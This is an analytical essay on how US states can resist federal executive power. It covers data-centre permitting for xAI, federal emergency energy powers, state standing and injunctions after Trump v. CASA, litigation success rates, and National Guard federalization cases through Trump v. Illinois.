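xAI did the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it bought a former power plant to supply a second Memphis data centre. Mississippi officials, too, let it run turbines as temporary equipment. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that large turbines are not exempt from permits simply because they are portable. Mississippi's permit board nevertheless approved 41 permanent turbines in March. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued xAI in April over the turbines that had run without permits.

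The permits limited the number of turbines, required pollution controls and set terms that opponents could enforce in court. They did not prevent xAI from building one of the largest AI computing sites in the world or noticeably delay it. Mississippi had little desire to stop or slow the project, since its governor had announced in January that xAI would invest $20 billion in Southaven.

Tennessee also had less control over the electricity than most states would have. Memphis buys power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies nearly all of Tennessee and parts of six neighbouring states. The TVA's board, whose members the president chooses, had to approve xAI's request for 150 megawatts. In 2025 Trump fired enough members to leave the board without a quorum.

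### Federal land, emergency orders and faster permits

A president who wants to avoid local zoning can offer federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land on five bases that October.

Local zoning usually does not bind the federal government on its own land, but a private company there can still face state environmental rules. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The justices said the state could limit environmental damage but assumed it could not decide how federal land is used. Congress has also required federal facilities to obey state air and water rules, though the president can exempt a facility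 from many air rules for a year at a time by finding that the country's "paramount interest" requires it. The immunity of federal property and contractors may restrict states further.

A data centre on an air base also needs power. Federal agencies must generally follow state utility law when they buy electricity, so a base usually cannot buy from a supplier that the state has not authorised. A president could avoid the utility by having a company build a power plant on the base, but that would take time and expensive equipment. Buyers of gas turbines already faced waits of several years in 2025.

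Emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act are faster. They let the energy secretary require power plants to run, or utilities to make temporary connections, during a war or an energy emergency. The definition of an emergency includes "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", which could describe the growth of data centres. If an order requires a company to break a state environmental law, doing so does not legally count as a violation. An order that requires this expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

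Wright has used this power against a state's plans. In May 2025 he ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open. State regulators had approved its closure, which was due eight days later. He has renewed the order repeatedly, and Michigan's attorney general challenged him in court. The orders can also work against data centres. During a winter storm in January 2026, Wright authorised grid operators to use data centres' backup generators to keep homes supplied.

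Wright appears not to have used section 202(c) to connect a data centre that a state had refused. Doing so would be much harder to defend than keeping an old plant open. A connection ordered under the section is supposed to be temporary, while a data centre is meant to run for decades, and demand that utilities have forecast for years is hard to describe as "sudden". But judges often defer to the executive in an emergency, and a site could train a model before the court ruled. Even so, the section gives the secretary no power to rezone land or build anything.

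Faster federal permits make the least difference. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to speed up reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, but a typical site on private land needs few federal permits. He could help more with transmission lines, because Congress has let FERC approve lines in certain corridors even after a state refuses. FERC has rarely, if ever, used that power.

Congress could let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approve data centres and their power lines over a state's objection, and let the builders take the land they need. It already does both for interstate gas pipelines. The states' control over electricity comes mostly from a federal statute, and Congress could reduce it by passing another.

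### What a state could do with this leverage

A state has the most influence before construction starts. Once a company has its permits and has spent billions on a building, constitutional protections for property make the permits hard to revoke. Most moratoria therefore apply only to new sites. A Wisconsin bill would have covered operating data centres as well, but by June 2026 it had only been introduced. Utilities also have a duty to serve existing customers, and a commission that cut off one data centre for political reasons would almost certainly lose in court.

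Blocking new data centres would slow AI companies' progress for years before it affected what a president could do with the models available now. Training the next generation of models may need new gigawatt sites, but using an existing model to search government files or rank targets for investigation needs far less computing, and the companies already have enough running for that.

Competition between states weakens their leverage further. At least 36 states offer tax breaks for data centres. A state that wins a lawsuit over a federal policy may protect other states too, but a developer refused by one state can build in another. A president who wants a site built needs only one willing state with enough electricity. Such a state may be hard to find, since none has many gigawatts to spare, and a large group of states that set similar terms could slow the industry considerably. States have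 shown little sign of doing this, because their objections are mostly about utility bills, noise and water, and a governor cannot easily turn those objections into opposition to the White House.

A town also cannot easily demand political promises in exchange for a permit. Under *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and later cases, any property or money that officials require from a developer in exchange for a permit must relate to the harm the project would cause and be roughly proportionate to it. A county can make a data centre's developer pay for a road or a water main, but it would struggle to justify a condition about how a federal agency uses the computers inside.

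Tax breaks are more promising, because no company has a right to one. A legislature could grant its exemption only to operators that publish their electricity use, accept independent security audits and tell the state when a site changes hands. Notice of a transfer would be particularly useful if a president were quietly putting an ally in charge of the computers. The terms would have to cover every operator, because intergovernmental immunity bars states from singling out federal contractors.

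## When states sue the federal executive, what can courts order?

Permits and tax breaks give a state influence over companies, but to stop a federal agency, a state usually has to sue it. Democratic state attorneys general sued the second Trump administration well over 100 times in its first 20 months and won most of the early rulings. But a judge can hear such a case only if the state has an injury of its own, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court limited how many people a judge's order can protect.

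### The injury a state must prove

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. A state does not get standing merely by disliking a federal policy or being concerned for its residents. In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that Massachusetts could not sue on its citizens' behalf over a federal programme for the health of mothers and infants, because they are also citizens of the United States and the federal government represents them in that role. A state may sue a company or another state to protect its people, but it needs an injury to itself to sue the federal government.

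That injury can be fairly remote. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Rising seas threatened coastal land that Massachusetts owned, and five of the nine justices accepted this as an injury even though American car rules would slow the rise only slightly. The majority also wrote that states deserve "special solicitude" when they sue, but the Court has seldom relied on that idea since.

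Financial harm is easier to prove. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), Bloomberg Law recounts, six Republican-led states sued to block President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt. A student loan servicer that Missouri had created stood to lose about $44 million a year in fees. That expected loss was enough for the whole case to go ahead, and the states won.

A week earlier, in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court had ruled 8–1 against Texas and Louisiana, which complained that Biden's officials were arresting too few immigrants. The states had shown that the policy cost them money, for instance in running their jails. But the main opinion reasoned that courts do not order the executive to arrest or prosecute more people, and it warned that states have a weaker claim when a federal policy affects their budgets only indirectly.

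Democratic states have met the same obstacle. Maryland and other states sued when the Trump administration fired thousands of recently hired federal workers without the notice that would have helped states prepare for the newly unemployed. They won an injunction, but an appeals court threw it out in 2025 because the states lacked standing. New York and its allies had more success challenging political appointees' access to the Treasury's payment systems, which hold the states' bank details. They won an injunction, and a narrowed version was still in force in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026).

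### The birthright citizenship cases

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) arose from an executive order that Trump signed on his first day back in office. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In the order, Trump told agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of babies whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or permanent resident. Individuals, organisations and states sued. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington state each issued a universal injunction, a court order that stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who did not sue.

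The administration asked the Supreme Court to narrow those injunctions, but not to decide whether Trump's order was constitutional. On 27 June 2025 six justices agreed that universal injunctions probably exceed the courts' power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that Congress, in the Judiciary Act of 1789, gave federal courts only the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity could grant at the time. Those courts settled disputes between particular parties, and Barrett found nothing like a universal injunction in the country's early history.

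A judge may still give each plaintiff "complete relief", meaning an order broad enough to cure that plaintiff's own injury. If a pregnant woman sues, an order protecting her child's citizenship gives her complete relief, and extending it to other people's children would add nothing for her. Complete relief is harder to define for states, which argued that families move and babies are born across state lines, so an injunction covering only some states would make benefits that depend on citizenship unworkable to run. The administration replied that a narrower order would be enough. The justices left that dispute to the lower courts, along with the administration's claim that the states lacked standing because they were asserting the rights of individuals.

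There are good reasons to limit universal injunctions. Any one of more than 600 trial judges could halt a national policy, and challengers could choose a court where they expected a sympathetic one. Republican-led states had used the same tactic against Biden. But narrow orders have a serious drawback. According to the Congressional Research Service, a government that keeps losing can obey the orders for the few people who sued, decline to appeal, and go on applying the policy to everyone else, so the Supreme Court never gets a chance to strike it down.

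Even after *CASA*, appeals courts in San Francisco and Boston upheld universal injunctions for the states against Trump's birthright citizenship order, because the judges could find no workable way to narrow them. The states had shown that they would need new systems to check parents' immigration status before providing health benefits, the ABA Journal reported. Families in New Hampshire brought a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Judge Joseph Laplante blocked the order for all affected children, which had much the same effect as a universal injunction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump legal wins muddled by continued lower court losses*.

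The final ruling came in the New Hampshire case, which states did not bring. On 30 June 2026 five justices held that Trump's order violates the Fourteenth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains that Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast a sixth vote against the order on narrower grounds. He thought it violated a 1940 immigration statute, which Congress could change. States helped keep the order blocked for 17 months, and it never took effect.

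### Orders that protect people who did not sue

*CASA* has reduced the use of universal injunctions less than many people expected. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 in the five months before the ruling, of which 14 were still in force a year later. Courts issued 16 new ones in that year. A drop in executive orders probably explains some of the slowdown. Trump signed 164 before the ruling and 104 in the year after it.

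States were plaintiffs in only three of the 16 new cases, so courts have not reserved complete relief for states. Such relief can still be powerful. In early 2026 a federal judge in Washington state insisted that he was giving the plaintiffs only "party-specific relief" from Trump's executive order on elections, but his ruling stopped parts of the order entirely.

Class actions are a less dependable substitute. A judge must first certify the class, which means checking that its members share legal questions and that the people suing will represent them fairly. A state is not a member of a class made up of its residents, so it must rely on private groups to bring the case. Some judges are also suspicious of class actions. In January 2026 an appeals court paused an order protecting everyone who recorded or protested against immigration agents in Minnesota, calling it "just a universal injunction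 by another name". The trial judge had not yet certified a class.

The most useful remedy for states is probably vacatur, a court order that cancels an agency's action for everyone. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to "hold unlawful and set aside agency action" that breaks the law or is arbitrary. Barrett wrote in a footnote that *CASA* did not decide whether the Act allows vacatur. Lower courts have since refused to extend her reasoning to vacatur, including a conservative appeals court in Louisiana's case against the Food and Drug Administration.

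The Act covers agencies but not the president, so no court can vacate Executive Order 14365. A state has to wait until an agency acts on the order, and the agency's action generally has to be final. Even if the Federal Trade Commission adopts its draft statement on preempting state AI laws, government lawyers could argue that the statement is not final action because it changes nobody's legal rights. Justice Neil Gorsuch has also argued, in *United States v. Texas*, that the Act does not authorise vacatur at all. If a majority of the justices came to agree with him, states would lose more than they lost in *CASA*.

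### Cancelled grants

When a federal agency cancels a grant, states may have to challenge the decision in a specialised court. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), eight states had won a temporary order restoring grants for training teachers, but the Supreme Court paused that order by five votes to four. The majority treated the case as an attempt to enforce a contract with the federal government, and Congress sends most such claims to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, D.C.

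That court can award a state the money it should have received, but it usually cannot order an agency to restart a programme. By the time the money arrives, the state may have dismissed the staff and closed the project.

Four months later, the Court ruled in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, a suit by states and researchers against the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for cancelling hundreds of millions of dollars in research grants on subjects such as diversity and gender identity. The Court said that challenges to the cancellations belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, but that an ordinary federal court could still rule on the policy behind them. Barrett cast the deciding vote on both points.

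A state is therefore better off challenging a policy before it loses the money. States and universities did this when NIH announced a cap on its payments towards research overheads, and in 2026 an appeals court upheld a nationwide order against the cap. If an agency publishes a rule that denies grants to states with disfavoured AI laws, states should sue over the rule at once.

States don't always sue that quickly. In October 2026 California and its allies sued over more than $45 million in grants for modernising unemployment insurance systems, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration* (2026). The Labor Department had ended the grants 17 months earlier.

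### Emergency stays

The Supreme Court can also suspend a state's lower-court victory within weeks. In May 2025, New York and other states won an injunction against the dismissal of nearly 1,400 Department of Education employees. In July, the Supreme Court stayed the injunction, pausing it while the case continued, and gave no explanation. The injunction ended in October with the consent of both sides.

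A stay can in practice decide a dispute that it leaves legally unresolved, because an agency that has lost half its staff is hard to rebuild if the states win two years later. An agency that replaced its caseworkers with AI would also be hard to rebuild. The Supreme Court has also told lower courts to take its emergency orders into account in similar cases, so one unexplained stay can weaken several other lawsuits.

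Stays are rare relative to the number of lawsuits, but they tend to come in the most important ones. Democracy Forward (2026), a legal group that has brought many of the cases, calculated that about 25 of roughly 620 suits against the administration in 2025 had reached the Supreme Court in any form.

### How often states win

States had jointly sued the federal government nearly 100 times between Trump's return and early May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue States Take Up Texas Federal Suit Tactic* (2026). At that pace, they would pass the total for Trump's first term, which Farnsworth and Linford, who compile records of state litigation, put at 160.

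The most recent tally of results comes from the Progressive State Leaders Committee, an advocacy group that supports the attorneys general. Its total is higher because it includes suits that a state brought alone. The Colorado Sun reviewed the cases that one attorney general, Philip Weiser, brought or joined. Two wider counts cover challengers of every kind, including companies, unions and individuals. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reports the count by Just Security, a law and policy website. Stern, writing for the Association of American Universities, reports the count by Law360, a legal news service.

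| Tracker | What it counts | Cases | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive State Leaders Committee | Suits that state attorneys general lead or join | 136 by early September 2026 | 71 wins in 87 rulings |
| The Colorado Sun | Suits by Colorado's attorney general | 66 by 17 June 2026 | 36 policies at least partly blocked, 8 left in place, 22 undecided |
| Just Security (Goodman) | Suits by any challenger, with appeals counted as part of the same case | Over 1,000 by 19 November 2026 | Challengers won relief in 66% of cases with a district court ruling and 67% on appeal |
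| Law360 (Stern) | Suits by any challenger | Over 400 reviewed by 12 January 2026 | Administration won 83 and lost 150 |

The states' success rate is about 82 percent in both of the first two rows. *State Attorneys General File 100th Lawsuit Against Trump Administration* (Hardy, 2026) reported almost the same rate in April, when Democratic attorneys general claimed 55 wins in 67 cases. These figures cover many of the same lawsuits, so they don't confirm one another, but they suggest that states win more often than other challengers, who succeed in roughly two cases out of three. States have experienced lawyers, can often document a financial loss, and choose both their cases and their courts.

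A "win" may also be temporary. Just Security counts a two-week restraining order as a success, and The Colorado Sun described Weiser's results as largely preliminary. None of these percentages measures how many policies the states have permanently stopped.

Outcomes also vary with the subject of the lawsuit. According to Just Security's breakdown in EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026), challengers won 83 percent of environmental cases, but the administration won 51 percent of cases about the structure and staffing of the government. A state's lawsuit to stop a president from replacing federal officials with AI would fall into the second category, where challengers do relatively badly.

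The attorneys general in these coalitions are Democrats. Some Democratic governors take part where the attorney general is a Republican, as Pennsylvania's did in an August 2026 suit over mail ballots. Under Biden, Republican attorneys general brought the suits, and Texas often led. Paul Nolette, a political scientist who tracks these cases, told Bloomberg Law that modern partisan lawsuits by states escalated after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

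The partisanship of these lawsuits makes this check depend on elections, though it doesn't make the lawsuits wrong. Republican attorneys general would be unlikely to sue a Republican president over the misuse of AI, even if their own residents were the victims. But a single state with standing can obtain a vacatur that protects all fifty, so the opposition party does not need to hold many attorney general offices.

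### The tariff case

The litigation over Trump's tariffs reached a final ruling. He imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate foreign commerce during a declared emergency. A president might use the same statute to justify emergency control over AI companies. In April 2025 Oregon and 11 other states sued in the Court of International Trade, and small businesses brought separate cases.

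The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May, but an appeals court immediately paused the ruling. In August the appeals court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful and told the trade court to reconsider, in light of *CASA*, how far its injunction should reach. The government kept collecting the tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, and that ruling ended them for everyone, including those who had not sued.

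The case took ten months from the states' filing to the Supreme Court's decision, which is very quick for a dispute of this size. By then importers had paid well over $100 billion in tariffs. Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under a different statute on the day of the decision. In March a judge ordered the government to repay the earlier tariffs, but two days later suspended the requirement to comply immediately.

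The courts therefore blocked a president's most important economic policy, and he accepted that he could not continue it under the same law. But the policy was in effect for about a year first, and he kept part of it by finding another legal basis. The states' contribution is also hard to isolate, since the businesses would probably have won without them. A president who used emergency powers to take over an AI company's models could do a great deal in the same ten months that a refund would not undo.

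### Does the executive obey?

The administration has complied with many of the orders against it while appealing them, but it has also violated a significant number. In February 2025, after 22 states and the District of Columbia won an order against a freeze on federal spending, Judge John McConnell found that officials were still withholding some of the money.

*The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*, by Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026), documents why judges have stopped assuming that federal officials act properly and tell the truth. According to EconoTimes, the fifth edition, from October, lists 60 cases involving breaches of court orders and 112 in which judges distrusted what the government told them. *Federal Judges Chastise Trump’s Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct*, by McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo (2026),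 finds the same frustration among judges appointed by presidents of both parties.

The federal government seems to disobey court orders most often when the people affected have little power. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that judges documented the government ignoring their orders in 1,444 immigration cases. Most of these cases concern a single detainee, whom officials can transfer within hours. A state has more lawyers and gets more publicity, so ignoring an order it has won is riskier for the administration.

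A judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court, with fines or even jail. But the marshals who carry out a judge's orders work for the Justice Department, and the president can pardon criminal contempt. Judges therefore rely more on demanding documents and questioning officials under oath.

AI would make compliance harder to check. If a judge orders an agency to stop using tax records it obtained unlawfully, the agency could delete its copies and still keep a model trained on them. The judge would have to order the agency to delete or retrain the model, and would need an independent expert to confirm that it had done so.

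### Suing over secret uses of AI

All these remedies depend on a state knowing what the federal executive is doing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they could only guess that their calls were being intercepted. A few months later, Edward Snowden leaked an order that made Verizon hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now prove an injury, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the phone-records programme was unlawful.

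A state would face the same difficulty with a secret AI system. Even if a leak revealed that a model ranked fraud tips about the president's allies too low, a state would struggle to get a court to hear its case, because *United States v. Texas* suggests that nobody can sue to have someone else prosecuted. A state would have a better case if a health agency secretly used a model to choose which states' Medicaid programmes to audit, and the model singled out states that had opposed the president. An audited state could show an injury because audits cost money, but it would still have to show that the model's bias, rather than real problems in its accounts, led to the audit.

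The state's lawyers could start by comparing which states the agency had audited. Judges normally review an agency's decision using only the records the agency supplies, but they allow a wider search if there are strong signs of bad faith. This helped New York and other states challenge a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the official reason for the question was contrived. If the system were classified, though, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security and sometimes ends a case.

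The Freedom of Information Act offers one way around the problem, because a state can request federal records and sue if an agency refuses, without proving any other harm. The act exempts classified material and much law enforcement material. Congress could help more by requiring agencies to notify a state whenever an AI system influences a decision about the state's grants or uses the state's data. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that a plaintiff can be injured simply by being denied information that Congress has required the government to disclose. A state that did not receive the required notice could then sue for it without first knowing what the AI had done.

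## Can a president deploy National Guard troops in a state against its governor's wishes?

A president can override a governor and take command of the state's National Guard troops in some emergencies. The governor knows at once when this happens, whereas a secret AI system may go unnoticed for years. In 2025 President Trump federalized National Guard members over the objections of the governors of California, Oregon and Illinois. All three states sued, and he had withdrawn the troops from all of them by the end of January 2026. The court rulings barely address the Insurrection Act, however, which gives a president the most freedom to use soldiers inside the country.

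### Three kinds of Guard service

The Guard grew out of the state militias. On state active duty, its members are state employees who respond to disasters and civil disorder. Under Title 32 of the United States Code they still answer to the governor, but the federal government pays them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses* notes that they typically do domestic security and disaster work in this status. Federalized members serve under Title 10. The Oregon Legislature has a comparison of the three, which comes down to this:

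| | State active duty | Title 32 | Title 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | Governor | Governor | President |
| Who pays | State | Federal government | Federal government |
| Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? | No | No | Yes |

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. Under the Act, soldiers generally may not make arrests, carry out searches or control crowds. Prosecutors, who work for the president, have almost never charged anyone with violating it. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, argues that norms and historical practice do more than the Act's text to keep soldiers out of policing.

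Title 32 offers a president federally funded troops who can do police work, but only if a governor agrees. A state also cannot lawfully send Title 32 troops into another state that objects, according to *Understanding the National Guard*, a guide by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. A president who wants Guard troops in an unwilling state therefore has to federalize them, and they then normally cannot act as police.

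### The law Trump relied on

Section 12406 of Title 10 lets a president federalize the Guard if there is an invasion or a rebellion against the federal government, if there is a danger of either, or if the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The president must issue the order "through" the governor.

The section doesn't specify who decides whether one of these situations exists. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court ruled against a New York militiaman who had ignored a call to serve in the War of 1812. Justice Joseph Story wrote that under a 1795 law, only the president could decide to call out the militia, and that his decision was conclusive. The administration argued in 2025 that courts could not review Trump's decisions either.

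### California

On 7 June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump called up 2,000 members of the California National Guard. Within days he had doubled the number and added 700 Marines. Governor Gavin Newsom sued, and on 12 June Judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return control of the Guard troops to Newsom. Breyer found no rebellion, which he defined as an armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole. He also thought the deployment harmed the state by taking away thousands of Guard members it needed to fight fires and drug trafficking, according to JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control*.

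The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the judge's order the same day. A week later, three of its judges unanimously let Trump keep the troops while the case continued. Trump had appointed two of them and President Biden the third, according to Courthouse News. But the judges did not accept that Trump's decision was beyond review. Reason (2025) quoted their view that *Martin* did not let a president federalize the Guard "based on no evidence whatsoever".

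But the judges' review was "highly deferential" (Ninth Circuit, 2025). Trump's view of the facts and the law only had to be plausible and fall within a "range of honest judgment". Protesters had thrown chunks of concrete at federal officers and used dumpsters as a battering ram against a federal building's garage. The judges thought this was probably enough to show that Trump was unable to execute the laws.

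The three judges also thought the president had probably issued the order "through" the governor, because it went to the general who runs the California Guard and issues orders in the governor's name. On that reading, governors cannot veto such an order. In October, the full court declined to rehear the case. In a statement published with the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), Judge Marsha Berzon objected that the three judges had mostly deferred to the president's own view of whether his actions were legal.

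Breyer meanwhile held a trial on what the troops had done in Los Angeles. On 2 September he ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. Soldiers had set up security perimeters and traffic blockades, and helped control crowds. Their training materials listed such work as forbidden, but commanders had told them that a constitutional exception allowed it. Breyer found no such exception and barred the troops from police work in California. The Ninth Circuit paused that ruling too.

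By then only about 300 of the Guard members remained under federal command. Trump had extended their service in August and October, although Los Angeles had long been calm. On 10 December Breyer ruled that neither extension met the requirements of section 12406, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*. The last troops left the city on 15 December, just over six months after the first arrived.

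### Oregon

On 28 September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth federalized 200 members of the Oregon Guard to protect an immigration building in Portland. Trump had called the city "war ravaged". Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee from his first term, blocked the deployment on 4 October. She accepted that she owed the president a great deal of deference but found his view of Portland "untethered to the facts". Protests at the building had turned violent in June, but in the weeks before the deployment order they usually drew fewer than 30 people.

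The administration responded by sending about 200 of the California Guard members it still controlled, and Hegseth authorised up to 400 more from Texas for Portland, Chicago and other places. On the night of 5 October Immergut issued a second order, which barred the deployment in Oregon of federalized troops from any state. Without such an order, a president could get around a ruling on one state's Guard by sending troops from another state.

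On 20 October a Ninth Circuit panel suspended the first order by two votes to one, with Judge Susan Graber dissenting. The majority thought Immergut should have considered the whole summer's violence, not just the quiet weeks at its end. The second order still kept troops off the streets. On 28 October the court voted to rehear the case en banc, or before a larger group of its judges, which voided the panel's ruling. By then the Justice Department had admitted overstating how many federal officers it had diverted to Portland, a figure the panel had relied on.

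Immergut held a three-day trial and issued her final judgment on 7 November. She again found no rebellion and no inability to enforce federal law, and she permanently barred the deployment. The administration appealed and asked the Ninth Circuit to pause her ruling, but the court put off deciding that request until the Supreme Court had decided the Illinois case, SCOTUSblog reported.

### Illinois

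Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard on 4 October and federalized Texas troops for Chicago the next day, about 500 people in all, according to the ACLU of Illinois (2025). Protesters had gathered for weeks at an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) building in the suburb of Broadview. Texas Governor Greg Abbott supported the use of his troops, while Illinois Governor JB Pritzker opposed the deployment.

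Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on 9 October. She found no danger of rebellion. She also read "unable" in section 12406 to mean incapable, so the president could not rely on that ground while federal agents were still enforcing immigration law. She distrusted federal officials' sworn accounts of violence as well. Two of the officials had described the arrests of three people without mentioning that grand juries had refused to indict those three.

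A week later the appeals court for Illinois, the Seventh Circuit, kept the deployment blocked but let the troops stay under federal command. All three judges, two of them Republican appointees, agreed that political opposition is not rebellion and that the facts did not justify Trump's decision, even with substantial deference to him.

### What "regular forces" means

On 17 October, the administration asked the Supreme Court to step in. On 29 October, in *Order in Pending Case* (2025), the Court asked both sides whether "regular forces" in section 12406 means the regular military. Until then, both sides had agreed that the phrase meant civilian officers, such as ICE agents. On 23 December, the Court refused to let the deployment go ahead. Its unsigned opinion, *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), is about three pages long.

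The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the military. On that reading, a president can use this part of section 12406 only if he is unable to execute the laws even with the military's help. That test makes sense only where the military could legally execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids. So the president probably needs some other legal authority to use the military to execute the laws, and must then be unable to execute them with those forces.

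Trump had not invoked a statute that provides the authority. He relied instead on a power that presidents have long claimed under the Constitution, to use troops to protect federal staff and property. But the executive branch has also long maintained that such missions comply with the Posse Comitatus Act because protecting people and buildings is not "executing the laws". The majority reasoned that if protection isn't executing the laws under that Act, it probably isn't under section 12406, which the administration used to call up the Guard.

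Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result and with the reading of "regular forces", but he would have ruled only that Trump had not yet determined that he was unable to enforce the law with the military, as distinct from civilian officers. Kavanaugh thought a president would have great discretion to make that determination. On his view, Trump could perhaps have solved the problem by signing a new memo, but the majority's reasoning makes that much harder.

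Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had ruled for Illinois on an argument the state had given up in the lower courts. He also thought the majority had added words to the statute. He reasoned that a president whom the law forbids to use the army might be "unable" to use it, just as a driver with a suspended licence is "unable" to drive to work. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately on narrow grounds and listed questions the Court had never answered, including when, if ever, the Constitution lets professional soldiers enforce the law at home.

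Newsom's office later overstated the decision by describing it as a holding that the Illinois deployment was illegal, in a statement reproduced as *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). The justices said only what the law "likely" means, at an early stage of the case, and expressly left open how far courts may review a president's findings. Still, lower courts will usually follow such an opinion, as Kavanaugh acknowledged.

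### The case for protecting federal officers

The administration had a real problem protecting federal officers in Chicago. By Alito's account, more than 30 had been hurt by early October, and people had followed officers home and posted their addresses online. ICE officers at Broadview called the local police three times on 13 September while rioters threw rocks and slashed tyres, but the police did not come.

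Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, a city may refuse to help enforce federal law. This strengthens the federal government's claim that it may protect its own officers, because otherwise a city could block enforcement by failing to protect agents from a mob. In 1890, the Supreme Court accepted that a president may assign a bodyguard to a federal judge without a specific statute.

Some of Alito's evidence was weaker than he suggested. He wrote that an agent had to shoot at a driver on 4 October, but prosecutors had dropped the charges against that driver a month before Alito's opinion. The violence also doesn't explain why the president needed the National Guard instead of more federal marshals and guards, whom no governor can refuse.

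Kavanaugh gave the harder example of a mob threatening to burn down the federal courthouse in Philadelphia when the local police are outnumbered and the army cannot arrive in time. He feared that the majority's reading would stop the president from calling up the Guard even then. In most such cases the governor would send the Guard without being told to, but a governor who sympathised with the mob might not, and the president would then have to rely on the Insurrection Act.

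Kavanaugh also warned that the decision might lead presidents to use regular soldiers more often, since the Court did not question the president's claimed power to protect federal property with the army. That might be worse for the states, because Guard members usually live and hold civilian jobs in the state, while a Marine battalion has no such ties to the city it patrols.

The same power could matter if a president sent federal agents to take over an AI company's offices in San Francisco and a crowd surrounded the building. After *Trump v. Illinois*, the president probably could not federalize the California Guard just to protect those agents. But Marines could guard the doors, and government lawyers would argue that the Marines were only protecting federal staff. California would do better to challenge the takeover than the deployment, because the Marines' mission depends on the agents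 having a right to be there.

### Why the Insurrection Act remains open

The Insurrection Act is a group of laws that date from 1792 to 1871. One section lets a president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, and two others let the president send them without a request. Section 252 applies when "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages, or rebellion" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Section 253 applies when violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law or deprives people of constitutional rights that the state fails to protect. The president must first issue a proclamation ordering the people involved to go home.

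The Insurrection Act would give a president the legal authority that Trump lacked in Illinois. It is an express exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, so soldiers who serve under it may make arrests. It also lets a president call up the Guard directly, without using section 12406.

A state would have a harder time challenging such an order. Section 252 lets the president use whatever forces "he considers necessary", and judges might read *Martin v. Mott* as requiring them to accept his account of the emergency. A court could still ask whether the obstruction was real. But even an honest reading of section 253 could cover many situations, since a few people who conspire to block an ICE van arguably obstruct federal law.

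Presidents have rarely used the Act, more because of political caution than because of its wording. A president last invoked it in 1992, when California asked for help with riots in Los Angeles. The last president to invoke it without a governor's request was Lyndon Johnson, who did so in 1965 to protect civil rights marchers in Alabama. Trump threatened to invoke it in January 2026, during protests in Minneapolis after an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good. The army put about 1,500 soldiers on standby, but Trump did not send them and appears not to have invoked the Act since.

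### What the states prevented

On 31 December 2025, eight days after the Supreme Court's decision, Trump announced that he was ending the deployments in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, but suggested that troops might return. The results differed a lot between the three states.

| State | Troops involved | Presence on the streets |
|---|---|---|
| California | About 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines | June to December 2025, in falling numbers |
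| Oregon | 200 from Oregon, plus troops from California and Texas | A few hours in October 2025 |
| Illinois | 300 from Illinois and about 200 from Texas | Very briefly in October 2025 |

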